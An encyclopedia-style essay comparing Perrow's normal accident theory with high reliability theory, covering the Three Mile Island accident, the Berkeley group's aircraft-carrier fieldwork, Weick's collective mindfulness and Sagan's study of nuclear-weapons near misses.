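# Normal accident theory and high reliability theory after Three Mile Island

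## Three Mile Island and Perrow's case that some accidents are inevitable

In the study of organizations, normal accident theory and high reliability theory are rival accounts of how far people can prevent catastrophes in hazardous technologies such as nuclear power plants, chemical plants and weapons systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. He held that serious accidents are inevitable in certain kinds of system, however well people run them. High reliability theory holds that good design, management and culture can make hazardous operations extremely safe. It grew out of work by Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley, and by the psychologist Karl Weick, on organizations that seemed to do dangerous work almost without failure. The political scientist Scott Sagan gave that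 view its name in 1993, when he tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal.

Perrow had spent his career writing about power in organizations and was not a nuclear specialist. He turned to reactors because the commission investigating Three Mile Island wanted a paper on the organizational side of the accident. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalled that he quickly decided "something other than power was at work here".

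### The accident

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurized water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. There the heat boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine. By absorbing this heat, the feedwater also cools the core. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, keeps the pressure around the core steady, and a relief valve releases any excess. The core still needs cooling after a shutdown stops the nuclear chain reaction, because the fission products keep giving off heat for days.

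At about 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979 the feedwater pumps stopped, probably because a faulty check valve let water into the equipment for purifying the feedwater. Staff had noticed this fault before but failed to fix it. Backup pumps started, but no water got through because someone had left two valves closed after a routine test. About eight minutes passed before an operator noticed, a long time in this Babcock & Wilcox design, whose steam generators can boil dry in two or three minutes.

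Nothing was removing heat from the water around the core, so the water grew hotter and its pressure rose. The relief valve opened, as it should, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed again when the pressure dropped, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it. A lamp in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, but the lamp showed only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. According to Perrow (1981), in *Normal accident at three Mile Island*, the lamp was a cheap remedy for an earlier failure of the same valve. The valve had also been leaking for weeks, so the readings from its drain pipe, which might have revealed that it was open, were unreliable.

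As the pressure fell, emergency pumps came on and forced fresh water into the reactor. They would have protected the core if the operators had left them alone. But at the lower pressure some of the water in the core had begun to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, raising the level there. The plant had no gauge for the water level in the core. The operators thought the rising pressurizer level meant there was too much water, when there was too little. They had learned to avoid letting the pressurizer fill completely, which they called "going solid", because the system would then lose its cushion of steam and the pipes could be seriously damaged. So they cut back the emergency cooling.

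The valve stayed open for more than two hours, until someone who had just arrived in the control room worked out what was wrong. Over half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity reached the public. It took years to establish how bad the damage was, and in 1981 Perrow still believed that the core had not melted.

There is no real dispute about the outline of events. *The Need for Change*, the 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, describes an accident that began with mechanical malfunctions and was made much worse by human errors. It also says that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on.

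### Warnings that changed nothing

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, near Toledo, Ohio. The operators there had also watched the pressurizer fill and cut back the emergency cooling. They were luckier, because the reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity and they found and bypassed the faulty valve before it damaged the core.

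A Babcock & Wilcox engineer named Kelley investigated and wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with this equipment. His superior, Dunn, took up the matter. The memo then went to the customer service division and stuck there for months. As Perrow tells it, an engineer finally met the responsible manager at the water cooler and got an offhand reply to the effect that there was no problem. The engineer could not tell whether this meant no problem with filling the pressurizer or no problem with uncovering the core, and he let it drop. The President's Commission dated the written warning to 13 months before the accident. (Perrow's own figure of nineteen months since Kelley's first memo cannot be right, since it would put the memo before the incident at Davis-Besse.)

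A second warning came from Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that was thinking of buying a similar reactor. He wrote a report describing how a small loss of coolant could raise the pressurizer level and mislead operators into throttling the cooling. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission received the report in November 1977 and did not pass it on. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and answered nine months later, two months before the accident, that its engineers had already considered these matters.

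The President's Commission saw all this as a failure of communication. Perrow agreed with the manager who had testified that the memo had a low priority. Utilities were sending the regulator some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the relief valve alone had failed at least eleven times at other plants. No one could pick out the reports that mattered until after the accident.

This argument is persuasive about the 2,000 reports but less so about the memo, which described the mistake that operators would make and whose writer asked for one instruction to be sent out. Babcock & Wilcox sent that instruction soon after the accident. Perrow answers that some of the company's experts had feared that leaving the cooling on would fill the pressurizer. When operators at another plant followed the new instruction some months later, it proved dangerous, and the experts revised it to be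 closer to the old one.

### Operator error

The President's Commission wrote that the major cause of the accident was "inappropriate actions by those who were operating the plant" and supervising it. Perrow complained that the commissioners blamed everyone, but especially the operators. This is slightly unfair, because they also wrote that operator error, though a true explanation, did not identify the fundamental causes, and they described deficient training, confusing procedures and lessons from earlier accidents that never reached the control room. They also shared Perrow's view that combinations of small failures deserved far more study, since designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe.

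The commissioners and Perrow disagreed about the remedy. The commissioners thought that preventing another accident as serious as this one would take fundamental changes in organization, procedures and above all attitudes, though they did not promise that their recommendations would be enough. Perrow thought many such changes were useful but minor. He believed that this accident could not have been prevented and that others like it were bound to occur "even in the best of plants".

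Perrow argues that most operator errors in such accidents are "retrospective errors". The operators had to decide whether to cut back the cooling before they could know what kind of accident they were in. A commissioner made this point during the hearings, and the Babcock & Wilcox engineer who was testifying agreed. The indicators contradicted each other, so many alarms were sounding that the operators turned some off, and the computer printout ran up to an hour and a half late. When a sharp spike in pressure appeared, the operators attributed it to a faulty instrument, which was understandable because several instruments were faulty.

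Perrow also cites a study for the regulator in which the Essex Corporation attributed the human errors to poor equipment design, presentation of information, procedures and training. This supports his view that the operators were not to blame, but it does not show that the accident was inevitable, because better designers and managers could improve everything on that list.

### What makes an accident normal

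In the 1981 article Perrow gives a normal accident four marks:

- There are warning signals, but people can recognize them as warnings only in retrospect.
- Several pieces of equipment or design fail, which nobody can rule out because nothing is perfect.
- Operators make some errors, which generally do not look like errors until someone has understood the logic of the accident.
- The failures interact, and together do far more damage than they would have done singly. Perrow calls this "negative synergy".

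A normal accident, or system accident, is one in which several failures interact in ways nobody anticipated. Perrow contrasts it with the "discrete" accident, in which one thing fails and the backups contain it. Babcock & Wilcox preferred to describe Three Mile Island as a discrete accident, in which a valve had stuck and the operators had mishandled it. Perrow thought this preference natural because an owner can promise to fix a discrete fault. An owner who admits that the system itself is the problem must also admit that disaster will come at some unknown date.

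At this stage Perrow still used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as if they meant the same thing. *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999) separates them, and the usual form of the theory dates from that book.

Interactive complexity is the property of a system whose parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. It has little to do with sophistication. Perrow counts building fighter aircraft as linear because the stages follow one another in a planned order. Complex interactions arise when unrelated parts sit close together, when one component serves several subsystems, or when operators must infer the system's state from indirect readings. Interactive complexity is a matter of degree, and even the most complex system consists mainly of linear interactions. Ohio University's course review of *Normal Accidents* (revised 2011) gives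 a rough estimate that perhaps 90 percent of interactions in the vulnerable systems are linear, instead of 99 percent.

Perrow's best illustration is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to open where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. Nobody was watching for oil to travel from the tank to the engine room, because the ship's design included no such path.

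A tightly coupled system has so little slack or time that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. The steps must follow in a fixed order and at their own pace, there is only one way to reach the goal, and designers must build in any substitutes and buffers beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. Some improvisation is possible even in a reactor, but nobody should count on it. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept the coolant moving with two pumps never meant for the purpose, one of which soon failed while the other ran for days.

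Perrow sets the two properties against each other in a grid. One of his examples from each cell:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

When part of a dam fails, people understand what is happening but may have no way to stop it. The parts of a university affect each other in unexpected ways, but this hardly matters because, as Perrow's later encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* points out, the university can find a substitute for an absent teacher or retract a mistaken decision. In a nuclear plant, the parts interact unexpectedly, as in a university, and a failure can spread too quickly to stop, as in a dam. Perrow puts chemical plants, aircraft, space missions and nuclear weapons in the same category.

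Perrow placed each system by judgment and offered no way to measure complexity or coupling, which the sociologist Andrew Hopkins later made one of his main objections. A system's position can also change. In Perrow's account, air traffic control became less complex and less tightly coupled as better organization and technology let controllers keep aircraft further apart.

### Why better management is not enough

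Perrow argues that even a very good organization could not handle a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of organization.

If small failures can combine in ways no one foresaw, the people nearest to them are the only ones likely to understand what is happening, so control must be decentralized enough to let them depart from procedures written for other situations. But if trouble spreads within minutes, and one operator's improvisation can upset a distant part of the plant, control must be centralized, with everybody following a plan laid down by people who can see the whole system. In the encyclopedia article, Perrow says that it is "difficult, and perhaps impossible" for a system to be centralized and decentralized at once. In his experience, managers tend to choose centralization and lose what the operators could have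 contributed.

The "perhaps" matters because an organization that could switch from one arrangement to the other as conditions changed would avoid the dilemma. Perrow gives reasons to think such switching is hard, but he does not prove that it is impossible.

The other obvious response is redundancy, the use of backup parts, people or checks that should work when the first one fails. Perrow accepts that it prevents some accidents. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* gives his reasons for thinking that redundancy cannot prevent all of them. The backup may also fail, or it may work but be too small for the emergency. Designers also cannot provide backups for emergencies they have not thought of, which by definition include normal accidents.

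Backups also add parts, and so create new ways for parts to interact. Perrow draws on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed growing complexity for common-cause failures, in which one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards. Engineers had often added that complexity to reduce such failures. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, for example, a safety committee insisted that the builders add a piece of zirconium sheet as a safety device. The sheet, which did not appear on the blueprints, tore loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The misleading lamp at Three Mile Island was also a late safety addition.

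Sagan later examined how often redundancy backfires in practice, using nuclear weapons as his case. A more recent critique, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026), objects that redundancy is the only engineering remedy Perrow considers. That seems too strong given what Perrow wrote about air traffic control, but he does spend much more effort on why backups fail than on what else engineers might do.

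Well-run organizations evidently have these accidents too. One of Perrow's cases is the Dresden 2 reactor outside Chicago, whose owner was reputed to be one of the two best-run utilities in the country. A steam valve malfunctioned and the reactor shut down automatically. A stuck indicator then led the operators to believe that coolant was low, so they added water until it got into the steam lines. The resulting shock opened safety valves, which then failed to close. Pressure in the containment building reached 2.4 atmospheres, below the design limit of 5.1, and nothing terrible happened.

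### What "inevitable" means

Perrow used "normal" to describe the system, not how often it has accidents. As *Normal Accidents* puts it, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He claimed that if people run such a system for long enough, unforeseen failures will eventually combine, but not that this will happen in any particular year.

Suppose, for illustration, that each reactor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident in any year, independently of the others, and that a country runs 72 reactors, as the United States did in 1979. The chance of at least one accident in a given year is 1 − 0.999^72, or about 7 percent. Over thirty years it is 1 − 0.999^2160, or about 88 percent. Perrow did not argue from a rate like this, but his claim has the same form: a serious accident is unlikely in any one year but likely over decades.

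Not every system accident is a catastrophe. According to Ohio University's review, Perrow estimated that a tenth of the roughly 3,000 events nuclear utilities reported each year were accidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 a year, and none was known to have hurt the public. Other things also have to go wrong for a system accident to become a catastrophe. When a chemical plant at Flixborough in England blew up in 1974, few workers were there because it was a Saturday.

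This makes the theory hard to test. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a long safe record does not refute it. In 1984, Perrow explained the scarcity of reactor disasters by saying that there had not yet been time for them. The industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience, fewer than 35 of them with plants as large as Three Mile Island. In 1981, however, he had counted at least sixteen "serious accidents or near accidents" before Three Mile Island and expected about sixteen more within five years. That category is so loose that it would be hard to say whether he was right.

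### Abandon, restrict or tolerate

Perrow did not want to close down every risky industry. He compared technologies on their potential for catastrophe, including catastrophes from ordinary component failures, and on how much the alternatives would cost. This gave him three classes, with the following examples:

- **Abandon:** nuclear power and nuclear weapons, where he thought the potential harm enormous and the alternatives affordable.
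- **Restrict:** some marine transport and DNA research, which society is unlikely to give up but could make less risky with considerable effort.
- **Tolerate and improve:** chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and highway safety, where modest efforts would bring further gains.

Chemical plants and nuclear plants are in the same cell of the first grid, yet Perrow would keep chemical plants and abolish nuclear ones. His policy therefore depends heavily on his views about who gets hurt, as well as on the inevitability of accidents. He gave special weight to bystanders and future generations, who are exposed to the risk without having chosen it, and a reactor could harm both in very large numbers. Someone could accept everything he says about complexity and coupling and still reject the policy because they think the alternatives to nuclear power are worse.

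Perrow admitted that his weighing of costs was "impressionistic". The *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* reviewer called his treatment of the economics vague and superficial, and noted that he had omitted ordinary pollution. That omission matters a good deal when the alternative to a reactor is a coal-fired power station.

About half a year after the book came out, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to an industry Perrow had been willing to tolerate. He later concluded that Bhopal was not a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. He reached the same conclusion about the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

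## The Berkeley group's and Weick's case for nearly failure-free organizations

Perrow blamed Bhopal on large, avoidable mistakes. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began to study a few organizations that seemed to have avoided such mistakes for decades.

The Berkeley group did not start out as Perrow's opponents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) wrote that the idea of normal accidents appeared to be as well grounded in experience as in theory. They counted Bhopal and Chernobyl as normal accidents, though Perrow later denied that they were. But they also knew of organizations that did complex, dangerous work every day, under severe time pressure, and almost never failed seriously. Neither Perrow nor the rest of the literature explained how. The group called such a body a high reliability organization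 (HRO), meaning one that runs a hazardous technology, is required to avoid serious failures, and almost always does.

### The fieldwork

The group chose three cases: the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. It later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the *Carl Vinson*, where managers from the different organizations felt they faced the same challenges.

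La Porte was a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marines, Rochlin had trained as a physicist, and Roberts taught organizational behavior at a business school. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) describes how three senior researchers followed the two ships over three years, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. They split up to reduce individual bias, so one might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and the third learned in the tower how to launch and recover aircraft. They found formal interviews and questionnaires of little value because they did not yet know enough to ask the right questions.

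Bourrier, a sociologist who later did fieldwork at Diablo Canyon, adds that the group published little about its methods, which makes it hard for others to judge how it drew its findings from its observations.

The most detailed figures in the 1987 article concern arrested landings, in which a hook on the aircraft's tail catches a cable stretched across the deck. Each of the four cables has its own braking engine, and the crew must set all four for the weight and speed of each incoming aircraft. An engine set for a heavier aircraft than the one landing can tear the hook out, while one set for a lighter aircraft may let the plane roll off the deck into the sea.

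A carrier typically handled 8,000 to 10,000 of these landings in a deployment of six to eight months. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had handled 250,000, which required about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. On the newer *Carl Vinson*, nobody could recall a reportable incident of any kind in the first 70,000 landings.

Experienced petty officers and deck officers thought that six or seven serious setting errors had occurred across the fleet in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues used this figure to estimate an error rate of about one in a million, roughly the chance of a midair collision on a domestic airline flight. The arithmetic is plausible. If a dozen carriers had each made 10,000 landings a year for twenty years, their crews would have made 9.6 million settings, and six or seven errors would come to about 0.7 per million. But the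 estimate depends on the officers' memories, and the Navy kept no record of wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so the number of near misses is unknown.

The figures also leave out every other way of losing an aircraft. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other hazardous activities. So the crews had become extraordinarily good at one difficult, repetitive task, but carrier flying as a whole still had accidents.

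### A carrier flight deck

A senior officer described an aircraft carrier to the researchers by telling them to imagine San Francisco airport shrunk to a single short runway that rocks from side to side. Planes take off and land at the same time, live bombs lie around, and everything is covered in salt water and oil. The officer added that the crew, who are barely out of their teens and half of whom are new to aircraft, must try not to kill anyone.

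The researchers expected the Navy to manage this by formal orders and salutes. It often did, but officers from many units planned the next day's flying by arguing and negotiating, in person and by telephone. They appealed to a superior only when they reached an impasse, which was rare. Each officer resisted demands that would compromise his own unit's safety while pressing the others for as much support as possible.

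La Porte and Paula Consolini described in 1991 how authority changed with the pace of work. In routine conditions, rank and standard procedures governed, and almost the only decision was which procedure to apply. When some 70 of the ship's 90 aircraft were flying missions, people deferred to whoever knew the job best, often someone of lower rank. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted men, would "gently direct lieutenants and cow ensigns". The psychologist James Reason, who quotes this account at length, writes in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) that authority went back to rank when the pace slackened. In emergencies, people instead took up roles they had rehearsed.

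Air traffic controllers made a similar switch. When the wind shifted, they had to redirect traffic around three major airports, two large military airbases and five smaller airfields. They gathered around the radar screens, traded advice and compared the traffic with simulations from their training. The most experienced controllers led these discussions, whether or not they were supervisors.

Events on the flight deck could move too fast for anyone to consult a superior, so even the lowest-ranked sailor had both the authority and the duty to halt flight operations if he saw something wrong. His superiors might criticize his judgment afterwards, but they would not punish him for a mistaken halt, and they often congratulated him in public for a correct one.

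The rule is impressive, but it gives junior sailors less authority than it seems to. As Dulac and colleagues note, a junior sailor could decide only to abort, and the conditions for doing so were fairly simple. In peacetime a carrier can usually delay or divert its aircraft, so a mistaken halt does little harm. The operators at Three Mile Island had no safe default. After the reactor shut down automatically, they still had to decide how much water to put into it.

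The crew also checked each other constantly. As many as a dozen people around the ship might listen in on the circuits while others set the arresting gear, and people in two different places repeated the settings aloud. The talk sounded incoherent to an outsider. Experienced listeners hardly followed the words, but they reacted almost at once to any departure from routine.

Perrow objected that one event can disable several redundant safeguards at once. The Navy had partly allowed for this by putting the four engines in separate compartments, where separate teams set them by hand. All four teams could still set their engines incorrectly if the tower sent them the wrong information, so the tower had its own checks. These measures reduce the risk of common-cause failure but cannot eliminate it.

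Ships had too little space and too few jobs for the Navy to duplicate every post. Some units normally worked below capacity so that they could take over another unit's tasks. More often, people with other main jobs had learned enough to step in. In the center that directed combat, relatively junior officers made crucial decisions while others were "just watching". Somebody elsewhere on the ship or in the battle group could take over each of the center's tasks.

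All this is surprising given how quickly people left. Almost the whole crew turned over every forty months or so, and about half the officers left each year. New sailors kept arriving even during a deployment. Standard manuals could not make up for the lost experience, because they described individual tasks but gave little guidance on how to fit them together. Rochlin and colleagues thought no single person in the Navy knew all the tasks and how they were coordinated.

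The chief petty officers carried much of this knowledge from ship to ship. Many officers had also served on other carriers, and because the crew turned over steadily, a few people at a time, somebody was usually there to teach the newcomers. Everyone except the most junior was teaching one job while learning another, so the ship seemed to the researchers like "one gigantic school".

They even credited the turnover itself with making the ship more reliable, because newcomers questioned old habits, experienced crew members defended them, and constant retraining kept people from growing complacent. This may be right, but turnover cannot be enough by itself, since the same article cites studies of other military units in which constant turnover destroyed cohesion and repeatedly set back training. If the Navy gained from its turnover, it was because it trained people continually and had chiefs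 who could teach them.

### Weick on culture and attention

Karl Weick joined the Berkeley researchers soon after they started. He asked how so many people could act on their own judgment without getting in each other's way.

In a 1987 article, Weick argued that an organization has to centralize before it can decentralize. It first trains and socializes its members until they share assumptions about what matters and what to do. It can then let them decide on the spot, and their decisions will fit together because they reason from the same premises. In the passage that Reason quotes, Weick says that "compliance occurs without surveillance". Rules and hierarchy require someone to check that people obey, and they are little help in an unprecedented emergency.

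Weick also worried that a hazardous technology can get into more states than its operators can recognize. Operators usually learn by trial and error, but in these systems the first error may leave no chance to try again. He proposed that people could learn instead from simulations, imagination and other people's experience, which is why he took storytelling seriously. Someone who has heard how a colleague got out of trouble knows about another thing that can go wrong and knows that a person can handle it.

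Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, used carrier flight decks to describe coordination more closely. They called it "heedful interrelating", in which people contribute their own actions, picture the system of connected actions to which these belong, and fit what they do to that system. A sailor setting an arresting engine, for example, could simply enter the number he hears, but a heedful one also keeps in mind the pilot's approach and the other three engines, and speaks up when the number does not suit the aircraft he is expecting. Weick and Roberts called the resulting pattern a "collective mind". The pattern consists of what individual people do and how carefully they do it, so the term does not imply a mind beyond those of the crew.

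Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld drew the research together in 1999. Sutcliffe later told PSNet, an American patient-safety website, that the sociologist W. Richard Scott had asked why work on these organizations had not spread more widely into management research. The three of them described five processes, which together they called collective mindfulness:

- **Preoccupation with failure.** People treat small errors as signs of something larger and worry about the ones they have not found. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary from the Finnish transport agency, describes people who assume that each day will be a bad day.
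- **Reluctance to simplify.** They distrust the first neat explanation, because any simplification leaves something out.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** They keep track of what is happening now on the deck or in the control room, whatever the plan may say.
- **Commitment to resilience.** They prepare to contain and recover from errors, since they expect some errors to get past every precaution.
- **Underspecification of structures.** The organization leaves it partly open who decides, so that a problem can move to whoever understands it best. Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed this process "deference to expertise", which is the name most people now know.

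The last process restates what La Porte and Consolini saw when the pace on the carrier picked up. The other four are mostly about what people notice, whereas the earlier Berkeley work had concentrated on the conditions and structures that reliable organizations share. As Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* puts it, people in these organizations have to keep achieving reliability, even when their safety record is good.

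### An answer to the centralization dilemma

Perrow argued that a complex and tightly coupled system needs centralized and decentralized control at once, and that no organization can easily provide both. La Porte and Consolini, of the Berkeley group, replied that an organization can switch between the two as conditions change. Weick argued that it can have both at the same time by centralizing the premises behind decisions and decentralizing the decisions themselves.

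This is a strong reply to Perrow, because these organizations regularly came close to combining the two. But carriers and air traffic control may not be as complex and tightly coupled as a reactor, and if they are not, the reply is weaker.

Weick's version has another weakness. A shared culture prevents people from working against each other, but it does not help them recognize an interaction that nobody has foreseen, and it may make them all overlook the same thing. The operators at Three Mile Island shared the premise that the pressurizer must not fill completely. They acted on it together without waiting for orders, and their agreement made the accident worse.

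The five processes can be read as a remedy for this. Operators who were reluctant to simplify might have asked why the pressure was falling while the water level rose. Perrow would presumably call this hindsight, since they faced many other puzzles at the same time.

It is also unclear how many organizations could create such a culture. Reason found the evidence for switching between modes convincing, but he observed that the organizations in the Berkeley studies were either military or had many key people with military backgrounds. At Diablo Canyon, many operators and supervisors had served in the nuclear Navy and were already used to discipline, procedures and rank. A hospital or a chemical company would have to teach its staff much of that.

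### What the group claimed

The Berkeley researchers presented their cases as anomalies that existing theory could not explain, and did not claim to have refuted Perrow. A few organizations with excellent records cannot show that accidents are avoidable in the long run, and the 1987 article called its conclusions preliminary. La Porte later denied that the two bodies of work were rivals and regarded his own as a continuation of Perrow's. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, reports that Perrow rejected that relationship.

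They also did not suggest that this kind of reliability was cheap. The organizations they studied could afford long training, spare capacity and several people to check the same thing, which many businesses would regard as waste. On one carrier, the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from the training period before deployment. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher. The crew got through the exercise, partly because the referees changed how they evaluated the crew.

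Roberts admits that the Berkeley group studied parts of larger organizations, and that flight operations are only one of the things a carrier does. Reliable flight operations therefore do not guarantee that the whole ship is reliable. The *Enterprise* had lost no aircraft to a wrong setting in a million settings, but it ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues thought that a difficult exercise, which combined elements of two usually separate exercises, might have been partly to blame.

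Perrow also accused the researchers of getting too close to the people they studied. The researchers had certainly come to admire them. In their 1987 article, published in a Navy journal, they thanked the Navy as a "gracious host" and argued against cutting its time at sea. This does not make their observations false, and it is hard to see how anyone could have understood a flight deck without spending a long time on one. But their hosts had good reason to like the conclusions, so independent confirmation would have helped a great deal.

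### Choosing only the successes

A more basic objection is that the group decided in advance which organizations were highly reliable and then studied what they did, without comparing them with similar organizations that had failed. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. Roberts concedes that most high reliability research still does it.

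Suppose all the reliable organizations train constantly and check everything twice. These habits explain their success only if organizations that have disasters train and check less. Researchers can't find that out by visiting only the reliable ones.

A good safety record can also be luck. If a hundred plants each had a 5 percent chance of a serious accident every year, about 36 of them would have none in twenty years (0.95^20 is about 0.36), although they would be no safer than the other 64. A researcher who visited only those 36 would no doubt find some admirable shared habits. Luck could easily explain why one nuclear plant has gone a decade without a catastrophe, but it cannot explain the landings on the *Enterprise*, because the crews repeated the task far too often.

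The researchers answer partly by explaining their aim. Nearly everyone else was studying disasters, and they wanted to know how organizations with "a disposition to fail" had managed not to. Bourrier says they never intended to take a large sample or give recommendations, and quotes Rochlin: "Making things work better was not the reason for our being there". This is a fair defense of an exploratory study, but it also means that their findings are hypotheses. A manager who treats the five processes as proven is claiming more than the fieldwork can support.

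Rochlin also disliked the label because it seemed to imply some absolute standard of performance, and he would have preferred "reliability-seeking". In 1993 he listed six criteria for such organizations, mostly about the demands they face. For example, society requires them to be both safe and productive, they cannot easily trade one for the other, and they cannot risk learning by trial and error. None of the six requires the organization to succeed. Under this definition, a researcher could meet the objection by comparing reliability-seeking organizations that do well with others that do badly, but the original project did not make that comparison.

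Roberts had earlier used a test that does depend on success. An organization qualifies as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous business still in operation would pass, because one can imagine a disaster at every second of the day.

The fieldwork does contain a few comparisons of another kind, between carriers with more and less practice. One involves the ship that lost two weeks of training. Another involves a new carrier that one of the researchers watched as it left the yard, whose first crew could not arrange the aircraft on deck effectively. In both cases, the less practiced crews did worse or ran greater risks. The evidence is modest, but it supports the claim about training better than anything in the original studies supports the claims about culture or mindfulness.

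## Scott Sagan's test of the two theories on nuclear weapons

The Berkeley researchers had chosen to study organizations with good safety records, while Perrow had mostly studied accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined the organization that ran the American nuclear arsenal, because its safety record looked perfect. He searched formerly classified archives for near misses that could have become serious accidents.

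### Turning two literatures into predictions

Sagan needed two theories that disagreed, but neither group had written with such a test in mind. He combined the Berkeley group's work with that of other writers on risk, such as the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, and called the combination high reliability theory. In a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations*, he credits these writers with the plausible belief that well-designed organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties".

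Borrie, in *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for a 2014 conference on nuclear weapons in Vienna, reproduces Sagan's list of rival predictions. The most important ones concern four points:

| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Priority of safety** | Leaders put safety first | Safety competes with other goals |
| **Redundancy** | Backups make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | Backups add complexity, hide what is going on and encourage risk-taking |
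| **Decentralization and culture** | People with a shared culture respond well on their own judgment | Tight coupling also demands central control, and a democracy will not accept military discipline everywhere |
| **Learning** | Organizations learn from trial and error, helped by simulation | People deny responsibility, report badly and rewrite history |

Sagan considered nuclear weapons a hard case for normal accident theory because its predictions seemed likely to fail there. Everybody from the president down wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had plenty of money and could train its people constantly, keep them apart from civilian life and demand obedience. If accidents came close to causing a catastrophe even at SAC, organizations without these advantages were unlikely to do better.

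The case was only partly a hard one for normal accident theory. Perrow had already classed nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, so the technology favored his theory, although the organization favored high reliability theory. Sagan could therefore test whether an unusually capable organization could make up for a very unforgiving system, which was the main disagreement between the two sides.

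### The Cuban missile crisis

American forces went on alert in October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, crews began fitting nuclear warheads to missiles that the Strategic Air Command normally used for tests. An Atlas missile was already scheduled for a test flight, and nobody cancelled the flight. On 26 October the crew launched the missile over the Pacific while armed missiles stood nearby.

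The launch crew and the crews fitting warheads were all doing their jobs, but the combination was dangerous because a Soviet observer who knew about the warheads might have taken the launch for the start of an attack. There is no known Soviet reaction. The incident counts against the idea that good training and a shared culture are enough for safety, because the crew at Vandenberg could follow its procedures perfectly without seeing how the launch might look from Moscow.

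The day before, a guard at a warning center in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off an alarm. At an air base in Wisconsin, the alarm wrongly signaled that war might have begun. Pilots scrambled to their aircraft, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

Shortly before 9:00 a.m. on 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile that would hit the Tampa area at 9:02. The report went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for warning of an attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), which draws on Sagan's account, the operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. NORAD learned that the warning was false when 9:02 passed without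 an explosion.

Other radars that should have been able to check the report were not operating. Another facility, which normally told the operators when to expect satellites, had been given other work because of the crisis. The backups were therefore missing when a false warning was most dangerous. The tape is also a problem for high reliability theory's case for simulation, because here a simulation helped to create the false alarm.

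### The bomber over Thule

The United States had a large radar at Thule, Greenland, to detect missiles coming over the Arctic. If the radar went silent, Strategic Air Command (SAC) would not know whether a telephone line had failed or Soviet missiles had destroyed the base. SAC therefore kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead so its crew could report whether the base was still intact.

This backup proved useful on 24 November 1961. SAC lost contact with Thule, tried to call NORAD, and found that line dead too. Two separate failures at the same moment seemed very unlikely, so SAC ordered its entire alert force to prepare for takeoff. The bomber crew then contacted the radar station, and SAC called off the alert.

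A single AT&T switch in Colorado had failed. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, AT&T had assured the government that it was providing redundant circuits, but it was not. The supposedly separate lines failed from a common cause, which gives some support to normal accident theory. But the bomber did not depend on the switch and did what SAC had sent it to do, which gives some support to high reliability theory.

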